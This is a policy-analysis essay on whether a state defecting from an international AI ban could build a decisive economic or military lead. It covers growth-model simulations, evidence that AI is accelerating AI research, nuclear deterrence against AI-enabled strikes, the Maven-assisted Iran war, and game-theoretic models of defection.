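In Sytsma's "scaling wall" case, AI stops improving much and followers catch up quickly. Both λx and λz are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. A technology gap of 1 can then support a deployment gap of 0.1 ÷ 0.25, or 0.4. That deployment gap adds 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.02, to the technology gap each year, while imitation removes 0.25, so the lead shrinks. The formal test gives the same result, since λx × λz (0.0625) is greater than β × ρ (0.005). The lead halves about every four years.

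In the "development flywheel" case, λx and λz are both −0.2, so followers still imitate fairly quickly and AI does not improve itself. But β and ρ are both 0.9. A technology gap of 1 can therefore support a deployment gap of 4.5, which adds about 4 to the technology gap each year, while imitation removes only 0.2. The test fails, with 0.04 on one side and 0.81 on the other, and the lead grows. The AI in this case is only about as productive as a human worker, so a lead can become self-reinforcing without superhuman AI or an intelligence explosion if developers learn a great deal from wide use.

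Scarce hardware weakens this loop, because a bloc cannot deploy AI that it has no chips to run. The leader must first turn its extra income into data centres. If investment responds quickly and λz is negative, the lead fades when

λx + λh + μ < 0 and λx·(λh + μ) > β·μ

The table applies both tests to the four cases that Sytsma describes.

| Case | λx·λz | β·ρ | Lead with ample hardware | λx·(λh + μ) | β·μ | Lead with scarce hardware |
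|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.0625 | 0.005 | Fades | 0.06 | 0.0005 | Fades |
| Stable gap | 0.0225 | 0.08 | Grows | 0.015 | 0.01 | Fades |
| Development flywheel | 0.04 | 0.81 | Grows | 0.02 | 0.09 | Grows |
| Intelligence explosion | −0.01 | 0.01 | Grows | 0.005 | 0.015 | Grows |

In the "stable gap" case, the lead grows if chips are plentiful and fades if they are scarce. It fades with a half-life of about 32 years, so slowly that the follower might hardly notice. In the flywheel case, the lead grows even when chips are scarce, but more slowly. The logarithm of the productivity ratio between leader and follower doubles about every year with plentiful chips and about every four and a half years with scarce ones. Each doubling squares the ratio, so a leader that was 1.5 times as productive as the follower becomes 2.25 times as productive and then about 5 times.

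Scarce hardware can also protect the leader. If the leader's income lets it buy more chips than the follower can afford, the follower will have too few to use its own AI widely.

### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo method, running the model 4,000 times with each parameter's value picked at random from a range. Every value in the range was equally likely. The runs covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, each with fast and slow investment, and each run simulated 20 years.

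The lead faded in about 21 percent of the runs and grew in the other 79 percent. In 51 percent of all runs, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within the 20 years. An economy that starts level with its rival must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to get that far ahead in that time. In the other runs where the lead grew, the leader was on average only 30 percent richer than the follower at the end.

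A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. About 42 percent of runs reached the hundredfold gap after a three-month head start, and 60 percent did after a two-year one. The length of the head start had almost no effect on whether the lead faded, which happened in about a fifth of runs in every group. Slow investment made extreme outcomes less common but didn't make many more leads fade.

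These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they can't be read as probabilities. Sytsma let λx vary from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive, meaning that AI improved itself, in about five-eighths of the runs. A positive λx always makes the lead grow in this model, and these runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 runs in which AI did not improve itself, the lead faded in a little over half, and only 82 reached a hundredfold gap.

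The ranges for β and ρ also favour the leader. Both run from 0 to 1 because there was no evidence to narrow them. The product of their midpoints is 0.25, while λx·λz can reach at most 0.108 without self-improving AI. So when hardware is ample, moderate learning from use outweighs even the fastest imitation that the ranges allow.

Sytsma based the upper limit for λx on a 2025 paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson about automated AI research. Eth and Davidson report that better software has been doubling AI's effective computing power about every six months, which is a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year. They think automation could make this three to six times as fast. Sytsma took a factor of 4, assumed that half of software progress matters for the technology gap, and assumed that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying:

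0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

The half has some support in studies of past progress, but the quarter is a guess. Using the result as λx is also a problem, because a leader that does research four times as fast pulls ahead by the same 0.53 every year, whereas a λx of 0.5 makes the yearly increase grow with the gap. The calculation therefore supports a steadily widening lead better than an accelerating one. Even so, a steady 0.53 a year would make the leader's technology 100 times as good as the follower's in under nine years.

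### How much a follower can do about it

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could stop a lead that was on course to reach a hundredfold. The follower acted once the leader was five times as rich. It could try "full-stack denial", which restricts the leader's supply of advanced chips and its ability to build more data centres, or "ecosystem containment", which uses standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of allied and third countries. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold at the end of the 20 years.

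| Type of run | Follower's policy | Weak version | Medium version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself | Denial | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| AI improves itself | Containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| AI does not improve itself | Denial | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| AI does not improve itself | Containment | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

Denial worked better when the follower started earlier. In the runs with self-improving AI, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower started well before the leader was five times as rich, but that share fell quickly with later starts. Without self-improving AI, strong denial worked almost as well when it started later, although weaker versions lost some of their effect. These results come from only about 80 runs.

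A fivefold income gap is a very late point for states enforcing a ban to respond. They would want to act when they discovered the prohibited work, probably before it visibly affected the defector's income. How soon they could discover it is a separate question, but the simulations suggest that a delay hurts them most when AI improves itself.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that AGI replaces human labour perfectly, so production has no weak links. Sytsma shows that a lead could still reinforce itself if substitution were imperfect, but it would probably develop differently and take a different amount of time. Like the growth models without human labour, this one is mainly relevant to a broad ban or a freeze.

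The model's parameters also stay constant for 20 years. In practice, a larger gap might give followers more to copy and help them catch up faster. Sytsma notes that this effect would turn some of the runaway leads into very large but limited ones. The model also leaves out alliances, so followers cannot pool their resources against the leader.

The simulations leave out loss of control, which is their most important omission for judging an AI ban. In every run, AGI reliably does what its operators want, so the simulated economic gain is that of a defector that has kept control of its AGI. To estimate how tempting it is to defect, a government would have to discount that gain by the chance of failure.

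### How quickly rivals catch up

Chinese developers were only months behind American ones in 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best open-weight model scored about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. This is also a rough measure of the national gap, because Chinese companies make many of the leading open models. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) puts one of them, DeepSeek's V4, ahead of American open models but behind the frontier.

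American companies also catch up with one another. In the same month, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's general index of capabilities, while another Anthropic model and one from OpenAI shared first place. Mantell and Stewart note that this was the closest Google had been to the top since February.

A follower can copy a leader by reading published research or downloading open models. It can also use distillation, training its own model on many of another model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. A follower can also steal trade secrets. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies.

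These routes can close. Distillation needs access to the leader's model, so a defector could block it by keeping the system to itself. Companies are also becoming more careful about what they publish. When the evaluation nonprofit METR studied Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If every leading company did the same, λx would move closer to zero.

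Measuring a lag in months can also be misleading. If AI progress becomes twice as fast, a follower that remains six months behind has twice as much progress to make up, so the economic consequences of the lag would be larger.

The United States and China also lead in different parts of Sytsma's model. According to JPMorganChase, America's clearest advantage is in hardware, the gap between the two countries' AI models is narrower than benchmarks suggest, and China has a growing advantage in energy. The American strategy concentrates on the most capable systems (x), while China's concentrates on wide, low-cost use (z). If a country learns a lot from using AI, China's approach could eventually improve its technology as well. If it learns little, wide use will raise Chinese output without closing the technology gap.

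There is some evidence that the loop from income to hardware is working. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of the calculation. More revenue pays for more computing power. But these figures cover only a few companies, and μ concerns what a whole bloc does with its income.

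Sytsma chose the range of μ to represent annual spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP. US data-centre spending in late 2026, about 2.5 percent of GDP, would correspond to a μ of 0.025. At that level, if hardware is scarce, AI does not improve itself, and λx and λh are in the middle of their negative ranges (−0.15 and −0.235), a lead fades however much developers learn from use, because even a β of 1 is too small to sustain it. At 10 percent of GDP, a wartime level of spending, the lead grows if β is above about 0.2. On these numbers, the 2026 boom was too small to lock in a lead through investment alone, but a national mobilisation might be large enough.

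### Whether AI speeds up AI research

The value of λx matters most, and the evidence about it in late 2026 was contradictory. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it did find that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

Less than two months later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a different impression. He described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim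 the process runs on its own.

Both accounts could be true. AI can do much of a project's coding and debugging without shortening the project much, if people still have to choose experiments and wait for results. A company can also release models more often without improving them any faster. The safety report assessed the complete research process, so it is the better evidence on λx. But it was several weeks old when Kavukcuoglu spoke, and the lab's tools had probably improved by then.

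METR's study of Anthropic found a clearer effect. Its staff spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, where they examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that growth in training compute did not explain this. METR tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

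Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

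Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the company had already crossed it, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR (2026), in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, judged it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed a lower, early-warning threshold.

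Whether the acceleration compounds depends on whether AI can take over the parts of research that people still do. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch tested this by asking AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement, although the agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covered only one technique, and models have improved since, but it suggests that in autumn 2026 AI was much better at carrying out research than at coming up with the ideas.

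Replacing the factor of 4 in Sytsma's formula with METR's 1.9 lowers the result from 0.53 to about 0.16. At a steady 0.16 a year, a leader would need about 29 years to make its technology 100 times as good as its rival's. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, it would need more than 60. So if the acceleration of 2026 got no stronger, a lone user of AI research tools would gain a lasting advantage but would not quickly dominate. Automating nearly all AI research could change that, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

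In an open race, rivals have similar tools, so if AI speeds up research at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the gaps between them need not widen. A state that breaks a ban might be the only one with AI that does research, and then all of the speedup would add to its lead.

### How a ban changes the race

Sytsma's follower can start copying on the first day, but a country that complies with the ban cannot, because the ban forbids it to build what the defector has built. Without the imitation that normally closes the technology gap, every month of prohibited work adds to the defector's lead. Compliers can start copying only when they give up on the ban and restart their own programmes.

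The size of the lead depends on how long the defector works before the compliers notice and how long they then need to restart. Suppose a defector doubles the effective computing power of its AI every year and the compliers notice after one year. When the compliers restart, the defector will have about 2.8 times their effective computing power if restarting took six months, and 16 times if it took three years.

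Hardware would take the longest to rebuild. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. If a ban closed these facilities, complying nations would be years behind a defector that had kept some of its own. They could resume AI development much sooner if the ban let the facilities stay open for lawful work, with inspectors present. They would also need stored copies of their best models and engineers who still knew how to train new ones.

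Treaty drafters therefore face a tradeoff, because the chips and staff that would let a compliant state restart quickly would also let it cheat quickly. Removing them makes defection harder for everyone, but if one state hides enough to defect anyway, its lead lasts longer. The MIRI draft leans towards removal, and states that complied with it would also have to catch up on the research it restricts.

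AI developers constantly use one another's papers, software and open models, and a defector would lose most of this if every other country stopped developing AI. Suppose the defector's researchers had previously produced a third of the world's progress in AI software. If progress fell in proportion, effective computing power would double every 18 months instead of every six. If AI then made those researchers twice as fast, the doubling time would fall to nine months, still slower than before the ban. The real loss would be smaller, because competing companies often duplicate one another's work. The loss would be greater for a state that was behind and had relied on distilling a rival's models.

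A nation that breaks the ban in secret loses even more, because it has to keep its AI out of the wider economy. It gets little of the learning that β represents and none of the extra national income that would pay for hardware. This nearly closes two of the model's three routes to a decisive economic advantage, the development flywheel and the loop from income to hardware. The government could still fund the project from its military budget, but the lead would compound only if AI sped up its own improvement.

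A state that withdraws openly can use all three routes, but if its rivals kept their hardware, its lead when they restart might be only a few months. In Sytsma's simulations, even a three-month head start sometimes grew into a hundredfold gap, nearly always because AI was improving itself.

Restarting would be hardest under a broad ban, because the countries that complied would have given up even present-day models, and their engineers would have spent years on other work. Under a freeze, these countries would still be running large models every day, and could resume training fairly quickly in the first few years. Resuming would get harder the longer the freeze lasted, while a hidden programme would keep making discoveries.

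Under a halt on superintelligence, compliers that had AGI might restart fastest, but a short delay could also set them back the most. With λx at 0.5, the top of Sytsma's range, one year's delay multiplies the logarithmic gap by 1.65. A defector twice as advanced as the compliers would be about three times as advanced after one year and nearly seven times after two.

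## Whether an AI lead overcomes a nuclear-armed rival

A defector whose AI gets further ahead every year would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers built their arsenals with ordinary computers, so even a broad AI ban would leave those arsenals in place. To dominate such rivals, the defector would have to make their weapons useless or find a way around them.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) write in *The Manhattan Trap* that a new AI would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it raised military power too suddenly for rivals to match or stop it, and also undermined nuclear deterrence. They think superintelligence is more likely to meet these conditions than AGI, whose benefits might spread through the economy slowly enough for other states to keep up.

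### Routes to dominance

The fastest route to a decisive military advantage would be a "wonder weapon" that appears before rivals can prepare. Mitre's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), gives the example of AI so good at exploiting weaknesses in enemy networks that it could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike". The testimony is based on a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. Mitre asked what the government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1 percent of humans. He also described a slower route, in which armed forces adopt AGI widely and the military balance shifts, for example between forces that hide and forces that look for them.

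Any such weapon would have to overcome a rival's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to do this in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. An attacker could destroy the rival's whole arsenal in a "splendid first strike", disable the networks through which its leaders order a launch, or shoot down the missiles it fires back.

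The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes two more ways a state with a large lead could overcome a rival while leaving its arsenal intact. The state could extract many small concessions, none of them worth a nuclear war. It could also outgrow its rival until the rival could no longer compete, but only if its economic lead kept compounding.

### Why a few surviving weapons may be enough

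James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist, argues that AGI is unlikely to overcome nuclear deterrence. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that a nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended on the size of its forces, and so on its population, economy and allies. Now a nuclear-armed country that has lost every battle can still destroy some of the invader's cities, so invading it is dangerous however rich the invader is and however good its drones are.

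Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of America's. Winter-Levy estimates that the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times its economic power. They have still failed to make it give up its nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that a huge economic lead does not by itself let one state control another, though the comparison is not perfect, because North Korea could also do great damage to nearby Seoul with conventional missiles, and it gets food and coal from China.

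Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a side with stronger conventional forces. A country that kept to the ban and was defending its own territory or government would probably care more than a country that broke the ban and was trying to take it over.

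To escape this problem, an attacker needs either a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden stockpile at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned, in an operation that nobody can rehearse against the real target. If the strike depended on 100 independent steps, each with a 99 percent chance of success, it would have a 37 percent chance of succeeding. In a real strike, the steps would be linked. A method that finds one submarine can probably find others, but a hidden flaw in the method could cause it to miss all of them. Fearon doubts that even AGI could estimate the odds reliably without real tests.

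The defender can also keep adopting new countermeasures. Its generals could choose between plans by tossing coins in private, and no AI could predict the result. They could air-gap nuclear command systems, cutting them off from outside networks, and use printed code tables. If the attacker learned to stop ballistic missiles, they could switch to hypersonic missiles, which change course in flight, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities. Worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo. Fearon relays a suggestion that missile submarines could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies cannot follow.

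Most of these measures need no AI, so a state that complied with a broad ban could still use them.

In a 2023 book that Fearon largely agrees with, RAND researcher Edward Geist makes the stronger claim that no computer could solve the sensor-fusion problem that a disarming strike poses. Sensor fusion means combining readings from sonar, radar, cameras and other instruments into one picture of where everything is. Each extra vehicle or decoy multiplies the number of ways to match readings to objects, and some of the information the attacker needs is missing. Geist also expects AI to improve deception.

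Proofs that a problem is too hard for computers usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and an attacker might need only an approximate answer to an easier case. But a nuclear attacker has to be nearly certain, and the defender can make the problem harder by building more decoys. Winter-Levy agrees with Geist that the technical problems are very hard, but is not sure he would go as far.

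Fearon admits that he does not know what a defender could do if AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. But he argues that people cannot discuss policy usefully if they may imagine any ability that physics allows. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that humans speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon's argument is therefore most convincing against a defector with AI like that of 2026 and least convincing against one with superintelligence.

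### Finding submarines and launchers

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. Seawater blocks radar, modern submarines are very quiet, and an attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. AI could help the attacker by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and radar satellites, which can sometimes detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also discusses satellite lasers, which could detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones that could then follow them.

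The submarines' owner could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Tom Stefanick, an analyst whom Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean, but it never tracked them well enough for a splendid first strike.

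Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. That loss of confidence could cause trouble even if an attacker sank no submarines.

Mobile launchers, the trucks that carry nuclear missiles around Russia and China, are a more promising target for AI. American satellites and aircraft already collect more data than analysts can examine, and photographs of launchers in military parades could help train a program to recognise them. Even a rough location would help, because an attacker would need fewer nuclear warheads to bombard a smaller area. The defender could respond by covering roads with netting, building dummy trucks or driving the real ones faster. In a crisis it might also shoot down satellites.

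Command networks are the most uncertain case. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, and some states have bunkers 700 metres underground that could survive a direct nuclear hit. A cyberattack might delay the order to retaliate, giving the attacker more time to hunt for launchers. But testing the code on the real network would risk discovery, and the other side might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear war. Even destroying the network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order a nuclear response if an attack has destroyed the country.

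An AI ban could make the cyber threat worse. Under a broad ban, only the defector could use AI to find and repair weaknesses in its networks, whereas both sides can in an open race. Fearon thinks that if only one side had AI that could both protect its own networks and disable the enemy's, its conventional forces could benefit greatly, at least for a while. Under a freeze, compliers would still have AI that could help defend their networks, though the defector's might be better.

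### Whether AI could make a disarming strike affordable

Missile defence has always been much more expensive than attack. Winter-Levy says that a shield that might stop North Korea's missiles could cost the United States about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 space-based interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, because it would have to spread them around the planet.

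Pimpale argues that the high cost of missile defence, rather than physics, protects nuclear arsenals, and that AI could remove this protection. The important measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. The attacker has the advantage if a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, but the defender would have it if AI did most of the design and testing and an interceptor cost only $100,000. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s for the country that leads in AI.

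These numbers do not quite support the conclusion. A tenfold saving would bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. A price of $100,000 would require a hundredfold saving. Pimpale cites the financial accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 50 to 70 percent of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. That is possible for some parts. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

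A defence would only have to stop the surviving warheads, though, if a first strike had already destroyed most of the arsenal. Suppose the target has 600 warheads, roughly China's total, and each has the same independent chance of getting past the defence.

| Strike destroys | Warheads left | Defence stops | Average number that arrive | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 90% | 6 | 99.8% |
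| 99% | 6 | 90% | 0.6 | 47% |
| 99% | 6 | 99% | 0.06 | 6% |

Even if the strike destroyed 99 percent of the warheads and the defence stopped 90 percent of the rest, the attacker would still have an almost even chance of suffering a nuclear explosion. Warheads would also tend to survive in groups, because one large submarine can carry up to 200.

Strategists disagree about the value of a strike that leaves a rival with some nuclear weapons. Many academics think the prospect of even a few nuclear explosions would deter any attacker. US policy has long favoured damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that accepts this view might make bolder threats if AI could reduce the damage from retaliation. Pimpale adds that very accurate missiles could use smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people in the target country instead of millions,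 which might make leaders less reluctant to use them.

A government with such an advantage might still not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union.

The satellites, drones and interceptors would take years to build, and other states could watch the work. Even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, was three years. A country secretly breaking the ban could not build anything similar without exposing itself, but it could use AI to look for rivals' nuclear weapons in the intelligence it already collects. Winter-Levy points out that rivals might not notice such a breakthrough, and would then have no reason to move or hide their weapons.

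### Pressure on nuclear and non-nuclear states

A defector may not need to disarm or invade a nuclear power to achieve its aims. It could demand control of a disputed island, or use deniable cyberattacks to hold back a rival's industry. Nuclear threats are most believable when a state's survival is at stake, so they offer less protection against actions like these. But an aggressor cannot know in advance which action will lead its rival to escalate. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that a leader's decision to escalate may depend on domestic politics or even personal honour.

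The same author thinks an American lead would probably not defeat China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no AI industry. The author expects that Russia could fall so far behind that it collapsed politically, as the Soviet Union did, and that smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to dominate. On this view, nuclear weapons mainly give a state time to develop its own AI, and a state that complied with the ban would have to leave it to use that time. North Korea is a counterexample to the idea that falling far behind leads to political collapse, since its government has survived for decades while its rivals grew far richer.

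Most states have no nuclear weapons, and many have no nuclear-armed ally either. The defector could most easily use its military advantage against these unprotected states. Fearon mentions Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Great powers can already defeat many small states without advanced AI, so AI might make the most difference to a medium-sized defector with neighbours of about its own strength. Fearon guesses that once several states have AGI, better targeting will help defenders more, because attackers have to expose themselves when they advance.

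Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would be decisive. They cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI progress will not quickly produce military dominance. Military strength depends mainly on having many important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics could limit how fast a state can make them.

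They also think that rivals could steal the leader's AI. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five keeps out the most capable states. A country that obeyed the ban could skip years of research by stealing a defector's model, but only if it had kept enough chips to run the model.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how much AI can already speed up an attack. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps commanders select targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

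Nearly nine months later, Khamenei's son led the country, and Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told Newsweek that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The United States had carried out strikes at a very high rate without conclusively defeating a much weaker country.

The war is weaker evidence about a conflict between equals, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and American leaders did not have to fear losing a city. It is also unclear from the strike figures how much of the speed came from AI, since Maven includes ordinary data software and the United States could have hit many targets without it. A freeze at 2026 capabilities would let complying countries keep systems like Maven, so this advantage would matter most under a ban broad enough to cover them.

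On the first day of the war, American missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the military had not properly updated its record of the site after it changed.

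AI's role in the strike is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school as a target. Erfan (2026) reports in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI contributed. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision. These accounts are compatible, because a person can approve a target without having time to check it.

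Fast analysis did not correct an outdated record, regardless of who made the decision. A disarming strike would leave much less room for such errors, because mobile launchers can move within hours and a single missed launcher could destroy a city.

### From invention to usable force

The Pentagon started Project Maven, the programme behind the system, in 2017, nine years before the war with Iran. Armed forces often take this long to make full use of a new technology. Fearon gives the example of AGI that invents a brilliant way to use drone swarms, where somebody still has to build the factories, organise production and decide how the drones fit in with other forces. Different parts of the military want different things, and AGI cannot resolve those disagreements. The greatest military benefit may therefore go to the state that reorganises its arms industry best, even if another state invents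 the technology first.

Commanders would also need to test the new weapons and rewrite their plans. Winter-Levy expects these steps to take much longer than the technical breakthrough, especially for a nuclear strike, where one mistake could be disastrous. AGI could shorten planning and design but would have less effect on construction and large exercises.

This delay is a serious problem for a state that breaks the ban secretly, because it cannot train an army to use prohibited AI without telling thousands of people. A state that withdraws openly can reorganise its forces, but its rivals can use the same years to restart AI development and protect their weapons. Cyberattacks are the main exception, because a small team could prepare one without building factories or training troops.

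### Attacks based on mistaken beliefs

Even if AI could never defeat a nuclear deterrent, leaders might believe it was about to. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for peace than how quickly it arrives. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive weapon may launch a preventive attack before the rival becomes too strong. Mueller points to Japan in 1941, whose government entered a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. Chinese leaders who expected to lose the race to AGI decisively might feel similarly desperate.

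Fearon thinks a deliberate nuclear first strike is unlikely, but worries about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. Rendall and colleagues agree that such fears, even if unjustified, could make states "quick on the trigger". They also see reasons for restraint, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and attacking a nuclear-armed country is extremely dangerous. A government might still take the risk if it had clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

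RAND researchers have proposed ways to reduce this danger. Mueller advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled attacks, so that it can cope if a rival gets ahead.

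If a country complying with an AI ban discovered a rival's secret project, it would know that the rival had thought the project worth the risk of being caught. It might conclude that a decisive weapon was close and attack, even if the project was years from producing one or could never produce one.

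## When breaking the ban pays in a single decision

A government considering breaking an AI ban has to weigh the benefits of building the technology first against the harm that a rushed project could do to everyone, including itself. Several researchers have modelled this choice as a game that two states play once. In most of these games, a ban can hold only if both governments think the harm from losing control of the technology would outweigh the benefits of building it first. The models differ on how bad losing control would be, and on whether a state should still comply when it expects its rival to cheat.

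### The prize for coming first and the cost of haste

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues describes a race to AGI with only four numbers. Two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. One country develops AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other adopts it later and receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which covers the harm from loss of control, misuse of the technology and conflict between great powers.

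Suppose the other country keeps to the baseline. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Coming first instead of second is worth A − B, so accelerating pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

When this condition holds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is larger than the left-hand side, it is an assurance game.

For example, suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points, so the threshold is 0.2 × (100 − 20) = 16. The table shows one country's average payoffs for a cost below this threshold and a cost above it.

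| Cost of haste | Both keep to the baseline | Only this country accelerates | Only the other accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
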